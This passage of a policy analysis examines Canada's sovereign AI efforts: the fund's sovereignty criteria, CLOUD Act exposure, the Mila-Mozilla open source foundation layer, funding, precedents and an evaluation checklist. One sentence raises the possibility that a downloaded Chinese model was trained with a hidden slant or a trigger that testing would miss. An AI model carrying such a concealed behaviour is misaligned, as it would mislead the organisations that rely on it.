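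The four criteria also apply only to this fund, an ISED spokesperson told McIntyre (2026) for *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, though the spokesperson called the principle behind them consistent across government. Other programmes use different wording. ISED's *Program guide* for a planned national supercomputer, for example, calls for a "Canadian-located, Canadian-governed system". The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants Ottawa to apply criteria like the fund's to federal contracts in general. Until that happens, buyers have to ask whether a supplier that calls itself sovereign meets all four criteria or only has a data centre in Canada.

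The criteria cover the company that supplies the computing power but not what runs on it. A customer could run a Chinese model on American chips at a Canadian-owned host and still claim 80%.

### When a US court can reach data in Canada

Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, objects to the definition in *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He thinks the fund does fairly well on technological sovereignty and partly covers operational sovereignty, though the government hasn't said what "decision-making authority" requires. His main complaint is about data. Canadian courts have power over data that a Canadian-owned company stores in Canada, but courts in another country may too.

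The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the law that worries Canadians most. Fekete and Salloum (2025) explain how it works in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act*. US authorities investigating a crime can obtain a warrant ordering a service provider to hand over a customer's data, even if it is stored abroad. The provider must be subject to the jurisdiction of US courts and have the data in its "possession, custody, or control". To get the contents of documents or emails, investigators must show a judge probable cause that somebody committed a crime, and the warrant must specify the data they want. They can't use the warrant to collect data in bulk.

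Lawyers describe the first condition differently. According to BLG's *Data sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026), a company that Canadians wholly own and manage in Canada will generally fall outside the Act. Fekete and Salloum are more cautious, warning that a Canadian provider may come under US jurisdiction if it has subsidiaries, offices, employees, customers or infrastructure in the United States. Geist says plainly that ownership is not the test. The two law firms would both call a purely domestic host safe and an American subsidiary exposed. It is less clear whether a Canadian-owned host is safe if it also does business with Americans, as most hosts that want to grow will.

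| Where the AI system runs | Highest rate from the fund | Could a US court order someone to hand over the data? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own server, if Canadians control the company and it has no presence abroad | None | Unlikely |
| A Canadian-owned host with no US links | 80% | Generally not |
| A Canadian-owned host with US offices or customers | 80% | Possibly |
| The Canadian subsidiary of a US cloud company | 50% | Yes, if the parent has enough control over the data |

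The fund treats the two Canadian-owned hosts alike, but a customer worried about US warrants should distinguish between them. The condition on the company's own server is also easy to overlook. For example, a Québec manufacturer with a sales office in Ohio has a US presence, so an American court could send an order to the manufacturer itself.

In *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty* (2025), Geist argues that the market makes digital sovereignty hard to achieve. Small Canadian providers may have no US links, but they lack the money and security expertise to compete with the large American companies. The large telecom companies might build a good alternative, but their US links leave them as exposed as Amazon or Google.

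Canada makes similar demands of foreign companies. In 2025 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police sought data held by OVHcloud, a French cloud company, and a Canadian judge upheld the demand because the company had a presence in Canada. A French customer of OVHcloud who wanted protection from foreign courts had the same problem with Canada that Canadians have with the United States.

The risk to an ordinary business is probably small. In October 2025, Fekete and Salloum knew of no documented case in which a foreign government had obtained a Canadian business's data from a cloud service, and the large providers' own reports show few disclosures of business customers' content stored outside the United States. This evidence is not conclusive, because a US court can forbid a provider from telling a customer about a warrant. A prosecutor is unlikely to want a factory's machine settings, but a clinic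 or law office has more reason to care, because a single disclosure could seriously harm a patient or client. According to BLG, an organisation in Québec must also carry out a privacy impact assessment, including a review of the foreign country's laws, before it entrusts personal information to somebody outside the province.

Encryption can help with the second condition. The CLOUD Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt anything, so if only the customer has the key, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. This protects a stored archive, but not the text that a hosted model has to read. *Confidential computing* can protect that text by processing it in a sealed part of the hardware that the host can't look into. A simpler precaution is to choose a host that deletes each request after answering it. The host can't hand over last month's questions under a warrant if nobody kept them,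 so the buyer should ask how long the host stores requests and whether its logs include the text.

The government does not appear to have answered Geist directly. The closest it has come is an earlier Senate exchange, published in Hay's *Question Period*. Senator Katherine Hay asked what the government was doing to protect Canadian data held by companies such as Amazon Web Services from the CLOUD Act. Pierre Moreau, the government's representative, replied that the government was re-evaluating its relationship with the United States on many fronts, and he named three bills on online security. He didn't say whether a US court could reach a provider that meets the government's criteria. Geist quotes a franker statement from the Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments. It admits that foreign courts may still have power over data that stays in Canada or that a Canadian supplier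 holds.

Geist's own remedy is for Canada to modernise its privacy law and attach heavy penalties to disclosures that violate it, making it what lawyers call a blocking statute. A provider can ask a US court to cancel or narrow a warrant because obeying it would break another country's law, but that argument is weak if the other country's law has no serious penalty. The protection would be partial, since the American judge would weigh the conflict and could still enforce the warrant. It would, however, cover every provider that holds Canadian data, including the American ones that most Canadians use.

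### The partners' system, layer by layer

The three questions have different answers for different parts of the system that Mila and Mozilla propose. Suppose the manufacturer buys a server from Hypertec, fits it with American-designed graphics cards, loads Qwen, installs the foundation layer and connects it to the company's documents.

The *chips* do worst on technological sovereignty. Geist considers reliance on foreign chips, software and models largely unavoidable, and nobody in Canada could supply a replacement for a leading graphics card at short notice. The chip designer Tenstorrent has been lobbying Ottawa for sovereign AI contracts, according to McIntyre, but a buyer can't rely on that yet. Cards already in the manufacturer's server would keep working if exports stopped, so the manufacturer is protected for about as long as the hardware lasts (three years in the earlier cost example),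 or longer if it keeps a spare card.

Hypertec's effect on sovereignty depends on what it does after delivery. If it only sells the server, it holds no data or passwords, and its ownership hardly matters. If it hosts the machine or keeps a remote connection for repairs, the manufacturer needs to know who at Hypertec can log in and what links the company has to the United States. The fund's criteria are a reasonable start, but they omit offices and customers abroad, which the manufacturer can ask about.

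The *model* is Chinese, but that is less of a risk than it sounds, because its developer, Alibaba, receives none of the documents and can't switch off a downloaded copy. The training data is secret, though, so the manufacturer can't rule out that Alibaba trained the model to have a political slant or to respond badly to some unusual input. Testing the model on the manufacturer's own questions will find ordinary faults but would probably miss a deliberate one. The safest approach is to limit what the model may do, whoever made it.

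Mozilla is based in San Francisco, so the *software* comes partly from an organisation that must obey US law. An open source licence protects the copies users already have but doesn't guarantee them a role in the project. In October 2024 the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, removed about a dozen Russian developers from their list of maintainers to comply with sanctions. Russians could still download and modify Linux, but those developers no longer had a say in the official version. Canada is in a much better position with the foundation layer, because Mila leads the technical work from Montréal. If Mozilla had to withdraw, people who know the code would still be in the country, though somebody would have to pay them.

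Data is the most sovereign layer of the system because the documents stay in the building. The weak point is likely to be something people don't usually think of as part of the AI system, such as logins or backups. If the machine operator signs in with a company account run by an American cloud service, an outage at that service or an order against it could lock her out of a server twenty metres away. A nightly backup to a US provider would put the whole archive back within reach of a US warrant.

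A written questionnaire will miss some of these connections, so a drill is worth running. The manufacturer can disconnect the server from the internet for a working day and see whether staff can still sign in, search and get answers. It can then restore the system on a second machine from its own copies of the weights, software and documents, and load a different model to see how many test questions the system still answers correctly. The drill measures technological and operational sovereignty in hours of lost work, which are easier to compare between suppliers than their claims of sovereignty.

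### What a downloaded model protects against

Governments can interfere with the supply of AI models. In June 2026, Anthropic cut access to some of its models after a US order that cited national security. Hogg (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that the US government had "switched off an AI model in three days". The Council on Foreign Relations calls the shutdown the "Mythos kill-switch" moment, after one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and lists it with the trade war among the pressures on Canada's AI policy.

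A customer's contract with Anthropic offers little protection in such a case, because the provider has to obey the order whether or not it wants to keep serving the customer. A Canadian location doesn't protect the customer either. Hogg describes the off switch as an investment risk for provinces betting on data centres. An Alberta data centre that earns its money by running closed American models could lose that work because of a decision in Washington.

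The manufacturer's copy of Qwen would have kept working through the June order, and so would a downloaded copy of an American open-weight model such as Amazon Ergo. A customer who rented Qwen from an American host would have less protection, because the government could also give the host an order. That customer could move to another host with the same weights, which takes some work but doesn't require a new model.

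China's proposed export controls would affect future AI models. The draft, published on 16 October 2026, covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open source exports. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until China adopts a final list.

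The exemption is good news for anyone who already runs a Chinese open-weight model, but future releases are less certain. Officials can refuse or delay even a simplified licence, and a developer might decide that publishing the weights is no longer worth the trouble. Companies can also stop releasing weights for commercial reasons.

A downloaded copy doesn't improve by itself, so the harm from such a stop would grow slowly. If no better open model came out for a year, the 93-day lag that Raschka measured on 3 December 2026 would grow to 458 days. The operator who asks about clamp bolts would hardly notice, but the software team would, because its competitors would be using agents more than a year newer. The team could train its copy further on the company's own code, much as Thomson Reuters trained Qwen on legal material, but this makes a model better at a particular job and doesn't replace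 a new generation.

Avoiding Chinese models altogether now means using a less capable model. Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date, so a buyer who insisted on the best American open model was 84 days further behind than one who accepted Chinese models. Canada has Cohere's Command A+ and Switzerland has Apertus, and either might be good enough for answering questions about documents. Keeping tested copies of models from two countries is a sensible precaution. It takes some disk space and a few hours of testing, and it means that no single government can stop the supply of replacements.

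### Cooperation among middle powers

Few countries can build every layer themselves, so Mila and Mozilla present open source as a way for middle powers to share the work. This fits Canadian foreign policy. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney called for "variable geometry", or coalitions that change with the issue, so that countries don't have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

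Canada's work with Germany is the most developed example in AI, and so far it has relied on more traditional methods, namely investments in organisations agreed between ministers. The two countries have a Sovereign Technology Alliance. ISED's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) lists two recent joint commitments, one to invest in LawZero, the AI safety non-profit that Bengio founded, and one to support the growth of Cohere after its merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, calls the approach "sovereignty through partnership". These commitments show that middle powers want to cooperate on AI, but not that open source made cooperation easier.

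The partners' argument has some force because other kinds of cooperation can come with demanding terms. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, Geist (2026) asks readers to imagine that Washington had set the conditions for cloud providers behind Canada's digital turn towards the European Union. The other side would set the standard for Canadian privacy law, limit a "Buy Canadian" approach to sovereign cloud, and be able to suspend or revoke the deal. Canadian companies could compete for sensitive government contracts abroad only if the data centres, data and staff were there too. Geist argues that Canadians would find such terms hard to accept from the United States. A country that moves its dependence from Washington to Brussels may get a friendlier partner, but that partner can still change the terms.

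Open source code has no such conditions. A German hospital could install the foundation layer without Canada's permission, and if the two countries later quarrelled, it could keep the software and pay someone in Germany to maintain it. A Canadian company can already download Apertus, the Swiss model, without any agreement between the two governments. But downloading is a weak form of cooperation, because the Swiss paid for Apertus and a Canadian user who contributes nothing hasn't shared the cost.

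Sharing the work is harder, and Europe's experience is discouraging. Fekete and Salloum describe GAIA-X, a European initiative that began in 2019 to reduce reliance on foreign cloud companies. Six years and billions of euros later, it had not been widely adopted. Despite goodwill between governments, it had not given customers a product they preferred, and many European organisations still relied mainly on the global providers.

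Mila's partnerships with DFKI in Germany and Inria in France offer a more direct test of the claim. If engineers at either institute write parts of the foundation layer, have the authority to approve changes to it, and help a local hospital or company install it, open source will have produced the cooperation the partners promise. The ministers in Berlin also stressed common AI standards, and the interface contracts could become one if developers in several countries help write them. If all the maintainers work for Mila or Mozilla, other countries will have useful free software from Canada but will depend on Canadian decisions about its future unless they are willing to maintain their own version.

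## Paying for the project and judging whether it has delivered

A German hospital can rely on the foundation layer only as long as somebody is paid to maintain it. Mozilla and Hypertec have committed CA$6 million. The Canadian government has promised more, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have announced a figure.

### The federal commitment

The government launched its AI for All strategy on 4 June 2026. The text, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, covers open source AI in the last of its six parts, on international alliances. It warns that countries relying on a few closed systems can get locked in and struggle to adapt the technology to local needs. It describes open source AI as cheaper to deploy, easier to adapt and suitable for running on-premises when data is sensitive.

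Canada has committed to leading an international effort to "invest in and sustain" open source AI in the public interest. It has also committed to helping researchers, small businesses and non-profits adopt such AI, partly through an inventory and a "shared library of access tools".

The foundation layer fits the second commitment best. According to the strategy, about 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian businesses have adopted AI, compared with 26% in Germany. The government wants 60% of all businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. It probably can't meet that target without reaching firms that have no AI engineers, and the partners' package is meant for those firms.

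Neither commitment has a budget or a deadline. Jaxson Khan, who runs the consultancy Aperture AI, wanted "more specificity around what their goals are", according to Hemmadi's *Canada joins the movement to make AI more open source* (2026). Other parts of the strategy are much more specific. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) adds up about CA$2.86 billion in new spending, including items as small as CA$30 million for CanCode, which teaches children to code.

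In September, while Mila was still negotiating, AI minister Solomon said the support was "in the tens of millions" but declined to give a final number. That implies at least CA$20 million, more than three times what Mozilla and Hypertec are putting in. However, McLauchlan describes the money as support for Mila's open source work in general, so the foundation layer may get only part of it.

The federal budget of 5 November does not appear to have settled the amount. Its main AI measure would help Canadian AI companies get 500 megawatts of sovereign computing power, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026). Data centre builders prefer large customers with good credit, so the government plans to guarantee smaller companies' purchase commitments. The guarantee could make it easier to rent a machine for the foundation layer,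 but it doesn't pay anybody to write or repair the software.

Among other accounts of the budget, *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026* (Kervin, 2026) puts federal IT spending and research tax credits first, and *Budget 2026* (Bains, 2026) finds that the government favours research with commercial uses. Mila's money could still come from funds that Parliament has already approved, so its absence from the headlines doesn't mean the talks have failed. But the partners can't hire people based on a minister's estimate. When the agreement appears, the number of years it covers and whether it pays for maintenance will matter nearly as much as the total.

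### How the project compares with other spending

Several much larger sums appear in the same news coverage, but most of them have nothing to do with the foundation layer.

| Money | Amount | Form and period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla and Hypertec | CA$6 million | Mozilla's CA$5 million is "initial"; Hypertec's million is for the first year | The foundation layer |
| Federal support for Mila's open source work | "Tens of millions" | No announced agreement or period | Mila's open source assignment, including the foundation layer |
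| Québec's support for Mila | CA$36 million | Grant announced in February 2026 | AI research and talent |
| Commercialisation at the three national institutes | CA$130 million | Federal programmes shared by Mila, Amii and Vector | Turning research into companies |
| AI Compute Access Fund | CA$1 billion | CA$300 million at first, plus CA$700 million from the strategy | Subsidised computing power for smaller companies |
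| Federal stake in Cohere | Up to CA$1.6 billion | Shares, to be bought in stages | Growth of one company |
| Mozilla Foundation's assets | US$1.59 billion (about CA$2.2 billion) | Total held at the end of 2024 | Everything Mozilla does |

Québec's grant was not for this project, but it helps Mila keep researchers the project may draw on. The institutes also got less from Ottawa than they wanted. In July 2025 they and CIFAR, a research non-profit, asked for CA$434 million (Hemmadi, 2026). The strategy gave them the CA$130 million in the table and money for about 70 more research chairs, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). Researchers in those posts will mostly do research, so it is still unclear who will fix the software.

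The government is treating Cohere quite differently. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the investment at Mila on 29 October, Rieger (2026) reported in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*. The government will get shares in return, so it could eventually make a profit. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists Cohere's obligations, which include creating at least 1,000 technical jobs and committing at least CA$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030. The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports.

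A free software project can't offer shares, and most of its benefit goes to people who never pay for it. This is a good reason to fund it publicly, but it also makes the benefit harder to count than jobs at Cohere. The two investments may also compete, because Cohere sells businesses control over their data and the foundation layer would offer something similar for free. They would complement each other if the layer ran Cohere's open-weight Command A+ well and Cohere sold support to the organisations that installed it.

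Mozilla's CA$5 million is about 0.2% of its foundation's assets. Hemmadi gives the asset figure to show how small the open source alliance is beside OpenAI and Anthropic, which had raised about US$186 billion and US$61 billion by April. Mozilla could afford much more, but it also has to keep Firefox going, and most of its income has long come from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. If that income fell, Mozilla could easily drop a project that takes so little of its money.

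### Why a small budget can be enough, and what it puts at risk

Training accounts for most of the difference between the partners' budget and a leading AI company's. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about the size of the largest runs in 2025, would need about 350 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At an illustrative CA$3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about CA$1 billion before salaries, data or failed experiments. The partners' CA$6 million would pay for 0.6% of it.

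The foundation layer uses models that others have already trained, so its main cost is staff. If an engineer costs CA$150,000 a year with benefits and equipment, CA$6 million would pay for 20 engineers for two years. That should be enough to build a working system, especially since the partners are assembling existing components.

A small budget is more likely to affect testing. If users can choose among three model servers, four models, three search engines and two sign-in systems, there are 72 possible combinations, and a new version of any component can break some of them. The partners would probably test one or two combinations properly and leave users to discover problems in the rest. Users would then have good reason to keep the default parts, so the promise that they can replace anything would mean little in practice.

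Support is the other weak point. Five maintainers would cost CA$750,000 a year before anyone developed a new feature. The CA$6 million could pay them for eight years, but employing 20 developers would use it up in two, leaving nothing for maintenance. A hospital should therefore ask how much of the budget the partners have set aside for the years after release.

### Whether Linux and Firefox are good precedents

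Surman expects AI to follow the path of Linux on servers and Firefox on the web, where free software gained ground against a company that seemed unbeatable. He is right about what happened, but whether it could happen again depends partly on why it did.

Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux in 1991. It worked much like Unix, which already ran many large computers, so administrators knew how to use it and could move existing programs to it fairly easily. It also ran on cheap PC hardware, which cost companies far less than commercial Unix machines. Businesses such as Red Hat sold support. IBM committed US$1 billion to Linux for 2001 because it could earn money by selling servers and services for it. By 2017, paid developers were doing more than 85% of the work on the Linux kernel, and all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers ran Linux.

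Some of this applies to the foundation layer. If the partners adopt standards that developers already use, existing tools will work with it, as Unix programs did with Linux. Hypertec has a motive like IBM's, though a much smaller budget. The cost advantage is weaker than Linux's, since the small manufacturer in the earlier example would pay more for its own server than for a closed model.

Linux won over people who ran servers for a living, but it never took a large share of ordinary desktop computers. Those came with Windows installed, and their owners didn't want to learn how an operating system worked. A charity without an engineer is more like those desktop owners. Surman seems aware of this. In June he said that open source AI lacked a way to start a whole system "with a single click or command line".

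Firefox is closer to what the charity needs, because anyone could install it in a few minutes. When version 1.0 came out in November 2004, Internet Explorer had more than 90% of the browser market and Microsoft had not released a major new version for three years. Firefox offered tabs, blocked pop-ups, and opened most of the same websites. Its market share reached about 30% around 2010. Closed AI companies release new models every few months, so the foundation layer will face rivals that are still improving.

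Firefox's share then fell below 3% as people moved to Google's Chrome, which is built largely on Chromium, an open source project that other browsers also use. So open source won on the web, but Google does most of the work on the winning code and has the most influence over it. AI could go the same way if most organisations ran open models from a single developer. Firefox had a more lasting effect on standards, because website owners who wanted to reach its users had to stop designing for Internet Explorer alone. Mozilla and Mila could have a similar effect with their interface contracts, even if few people installed the partners' software.

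### Mozilla projects that ended and one that lasted

Mozilla has tried to break into several other markets. It announced a phone operating system, later called Firefox OS, in 2011, and the first phones went on sale in 2013. Apps were supposed to be web pages, so that no company could control which ones people installed. But popular apps such as WhatsApp were missing, and Android phones were getting cheaper. Mozilla announced in December 2015 that it would stop selling the phones through mobile networks, and it ended its work on phone software the following year.

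After Firefox OS ended, another company used its code to build KaiOS, which ran on more than 100 million simple phones and eventually offered WhatsApp. An open licence made this possible, but buyers of the original phones still lost their supplier.

DeepSpeech is a closer comparison because it was AI software that other developers built into their products. It turned speech into text on the user's own device. Mozilla published the first version in November 2017. In August 2020, after its income fell, Mozilla cut about 250 jobs and then concentrated on fewer projects. It published the last version of DeepSpeech that December. Some of the developers founded Coqui to continue the work, but the company closed at the beginning of 2024. By then OpenAI had released Whisper, a better speech model with open weights. Developers who switched to it had to change their programs because the two had no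 common interface.

Common Voice, which Mozilla started in 2017, is still running. Volunteers record sentences and check each other's recordings, and anyone can use the results to train speech software. It covers more than 130 languages, many of which commercial companies had neglected. Outside funders have also helped pay for it, including the chip company NVIDIA, which gave US$1.5 million in 2021. Recordings from 2019 are still useful without any maintenance, unlike the foundation layer, where running a server that nobody has updated since then is dangerous.

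These cases suggest two questions about the foundation layer, though they don't give a reliable failure rate for Mozilla's projects. The first is whether the layer can keep up with cheaper and better rivals. The second is whether enough people outside Mozilla could maintain it if Mozilla's priorities changed. Mila's leading role helps with the second, although Mila's funding also depends on political decisions.

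### Who maintains free software after the launch

Popular software can have almost no one maintaining it. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for two years. OpenSSL, a free encryption program, protected a large share of the world's websites, but the project had been receiving about US$2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Large technology companies pledged millions of dollars after the flaw was found.

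The programming language Rust had a better transition. Mozilla had paid for much of its development, and Mozilla's job cuts in 2020 put the language at risk. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Huawei already used Rust, and in February 2021 they joined Mozilla in setting up a foundation to support it. While they still have money, Mila and Mozilla would need to attract organisations with a similar interest. Companies that host open models are good candidates, since easier-to-use software would bring them customers.

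Governments can also pay for maintenance. Germany has done so since 2022 through what is now its Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds work on free software that businesses and public services rely on. Canada's strategy includes the word "sustain", which gives Mila a good argument for asking Ottawa to fund maintenance too. In the strategy, the government also promises to become an anchor customer for Canadian technology companies. A federal department could install the foundation layer and pay a Canadian company to support it, on condition that the company contribute its fixes to the shared code.

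Surman has also called on pension funds and venture capitalists to invest in open source AI. These investors need a return, so they are more likely to fund companies that sell services around the foundation layer than the layer itself. Such companies can pay for many improvements, but have little reason to fund a dull component that earns them nothing.

### Who decides on changes to the standard

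Suppose the first version of the contract for search components requires each result to include a page number. Somebody then wants to replace the page number with a section heading, because web pages don't have page numbers. The change is sensible, but every existing component would stop matching the standard, and the manufacturer's check on citations could fail. Someone has to decide whether to make the change, how much notice to give, and how long the old version will keep working.

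Torvalds has a strict rule that a Linux update must not break programs that worked before. This is one reason companies are willing to build on Linux. Mozilla and Mila could promise something similar, for example by allowing additions at any time but supporting an old version for at least two years after replacing it.

Mozilla and Mila haven't said who would make these decisions. Their September announcement describes the layer as free and open source but does not appear to name a licence or a procedure for changing the standard. It says the system will have "governance and access control built in", but this refers to an organisation's control over its own AI. The partners' invitation for others to join doesn't state what a new member would pay or whether it would get a vote.

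The choice of licence affects who will join. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 attracts businesses because they can build closed products from the code, but it also lets them keep their improvements private. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the changes. Under either licence, users who disagree with the maintainers can take the code and start their own version. In 2021, for example, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch adopted a more restrictive licence, and Amazon used the last open version to start OpenSearch. Amazon had enough engineers to maintain its own version, which a charity with the same legal right would probably lack.

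A small committee at Mila could reasonably make decisions during the first year, when the design will change often. After that, the standard should have its own committee, with members from organisations that use it and limits on how many seats any one group can hold. Mozilla.ai sells a hosted gateway and Hypertec sells servers, so both would have commercial reasons to prefer some rules over others. Another useful safeguard is the Internet Engineering Task Force's practice of giving a specification its highest status only after at least two independent implementations have worked together, which shows that people can follow the text without asking the original developers.

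### A checklist for March 2027 and autumn 2028

The partners expect to publish their technical standards in March 2027. Autumn 2028 is two years after the announcement and close to the end of the "next year or two" that Surman gave in April 2026 for making open source AI as easy to use as closed services. The thresholds below are suggested minimums, not promises by the partners.

| Test | Reasonable result by March 2027 | Reasonable result by autumn 2028 | What would count as failure |
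|---|---|---|---|
| Public code and licence | The standard and an early version of the code are public under a recognised open source licence | Outsiders write at least a quarter of the accepted changes | March: a document with no code, or terms that restrict commercial use. 2028: almost every change still comes from the partners |
| Second independent implementation | A public set of tests that any developer can run | Another team, without the partners' money or code, passes the tests | March: no tests. 2028: only the partners' own system follows the standard |
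| Replacing a part | A demonstration with two model servers | An outside organisation replaces its search engine and keeps its permissions | Someone has to rewrite the application, or restricted documents appear in the results |
| Installation by a team without AI engineers | Written instructions and one trial outside Mila | Four of five organisations get a correct, cited answer from their own documents within a working day | March: no outsider has tried. 2028: most need more than a day or the developers' help |
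| Systems still in use after six months | A public list of every trial that has started | At least 14 of 20 organisations still use the system every week | March: the partners name only successful trials. 2028: fewer than half still use it |
| Security audit | A named auditor and an address for reporting flaws | A published audit, with all critical flaws fixed | March: nobody is responsible for reports. 2028: no public audit, or a critical flaw still open after 90 days |
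| Memory moved between two providers | A published format with sources, dates and deletions | A second provider imports the memory with little loss | March: no format. 2028: users still have to copy and paste, or deleted facts return |

The partners have not promised a working system by March, but not having one by then would be a bad sign, because they said in September that they had already tested one from end to end.

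The installation test could easily make the project look better than it is. Whoever normally looks after the organisation's computers should do the installation, using a machine from a supplier other than Hypertec. Timing should continue until the system can answer an employee's question from the organisation's own files and withhold a document that the employee isn't allowed to read. It should not stop when a chatbot first replies, because existing tools already make that possible within minutes.

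For the six-month test, the partners need to list each organisation when it starts, so that those that give up are still counted. If 14 of the 20 organisations are still using the system, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A sample this size would be enough to tell a useful product from one that most people abandon. Showing that the foundation layer does better than a closed service would require also following a similar group of organisations that chose a closed one. The partners should count installations paid for by Hypertec or the government separately, because an organisation may keep a free server running without using it much.

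The memory test also needs a baseline, since the second provider's system might answer fewer questions after a move because it is worse at retrieval. The testers should give that system the same history directly, ask the same questions, and compare the score with its score after the import. If the score after the import is more than five percentage points lower, that would suggest the format loses something important. The test counts in full only if at least one large commercial assistant takes part.

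Ottawa plans to pay Cohere in stages and require regular reports, and it could tie Mila's funding to these tests in a similar way. The first payment could depend on the code being public and licensed, and a later one on organisations still using the system after six months. The agreement should also reserve some money for maintenance whatever the results, because a hospital that has installed the software will need security updates even if the project misses its targets.
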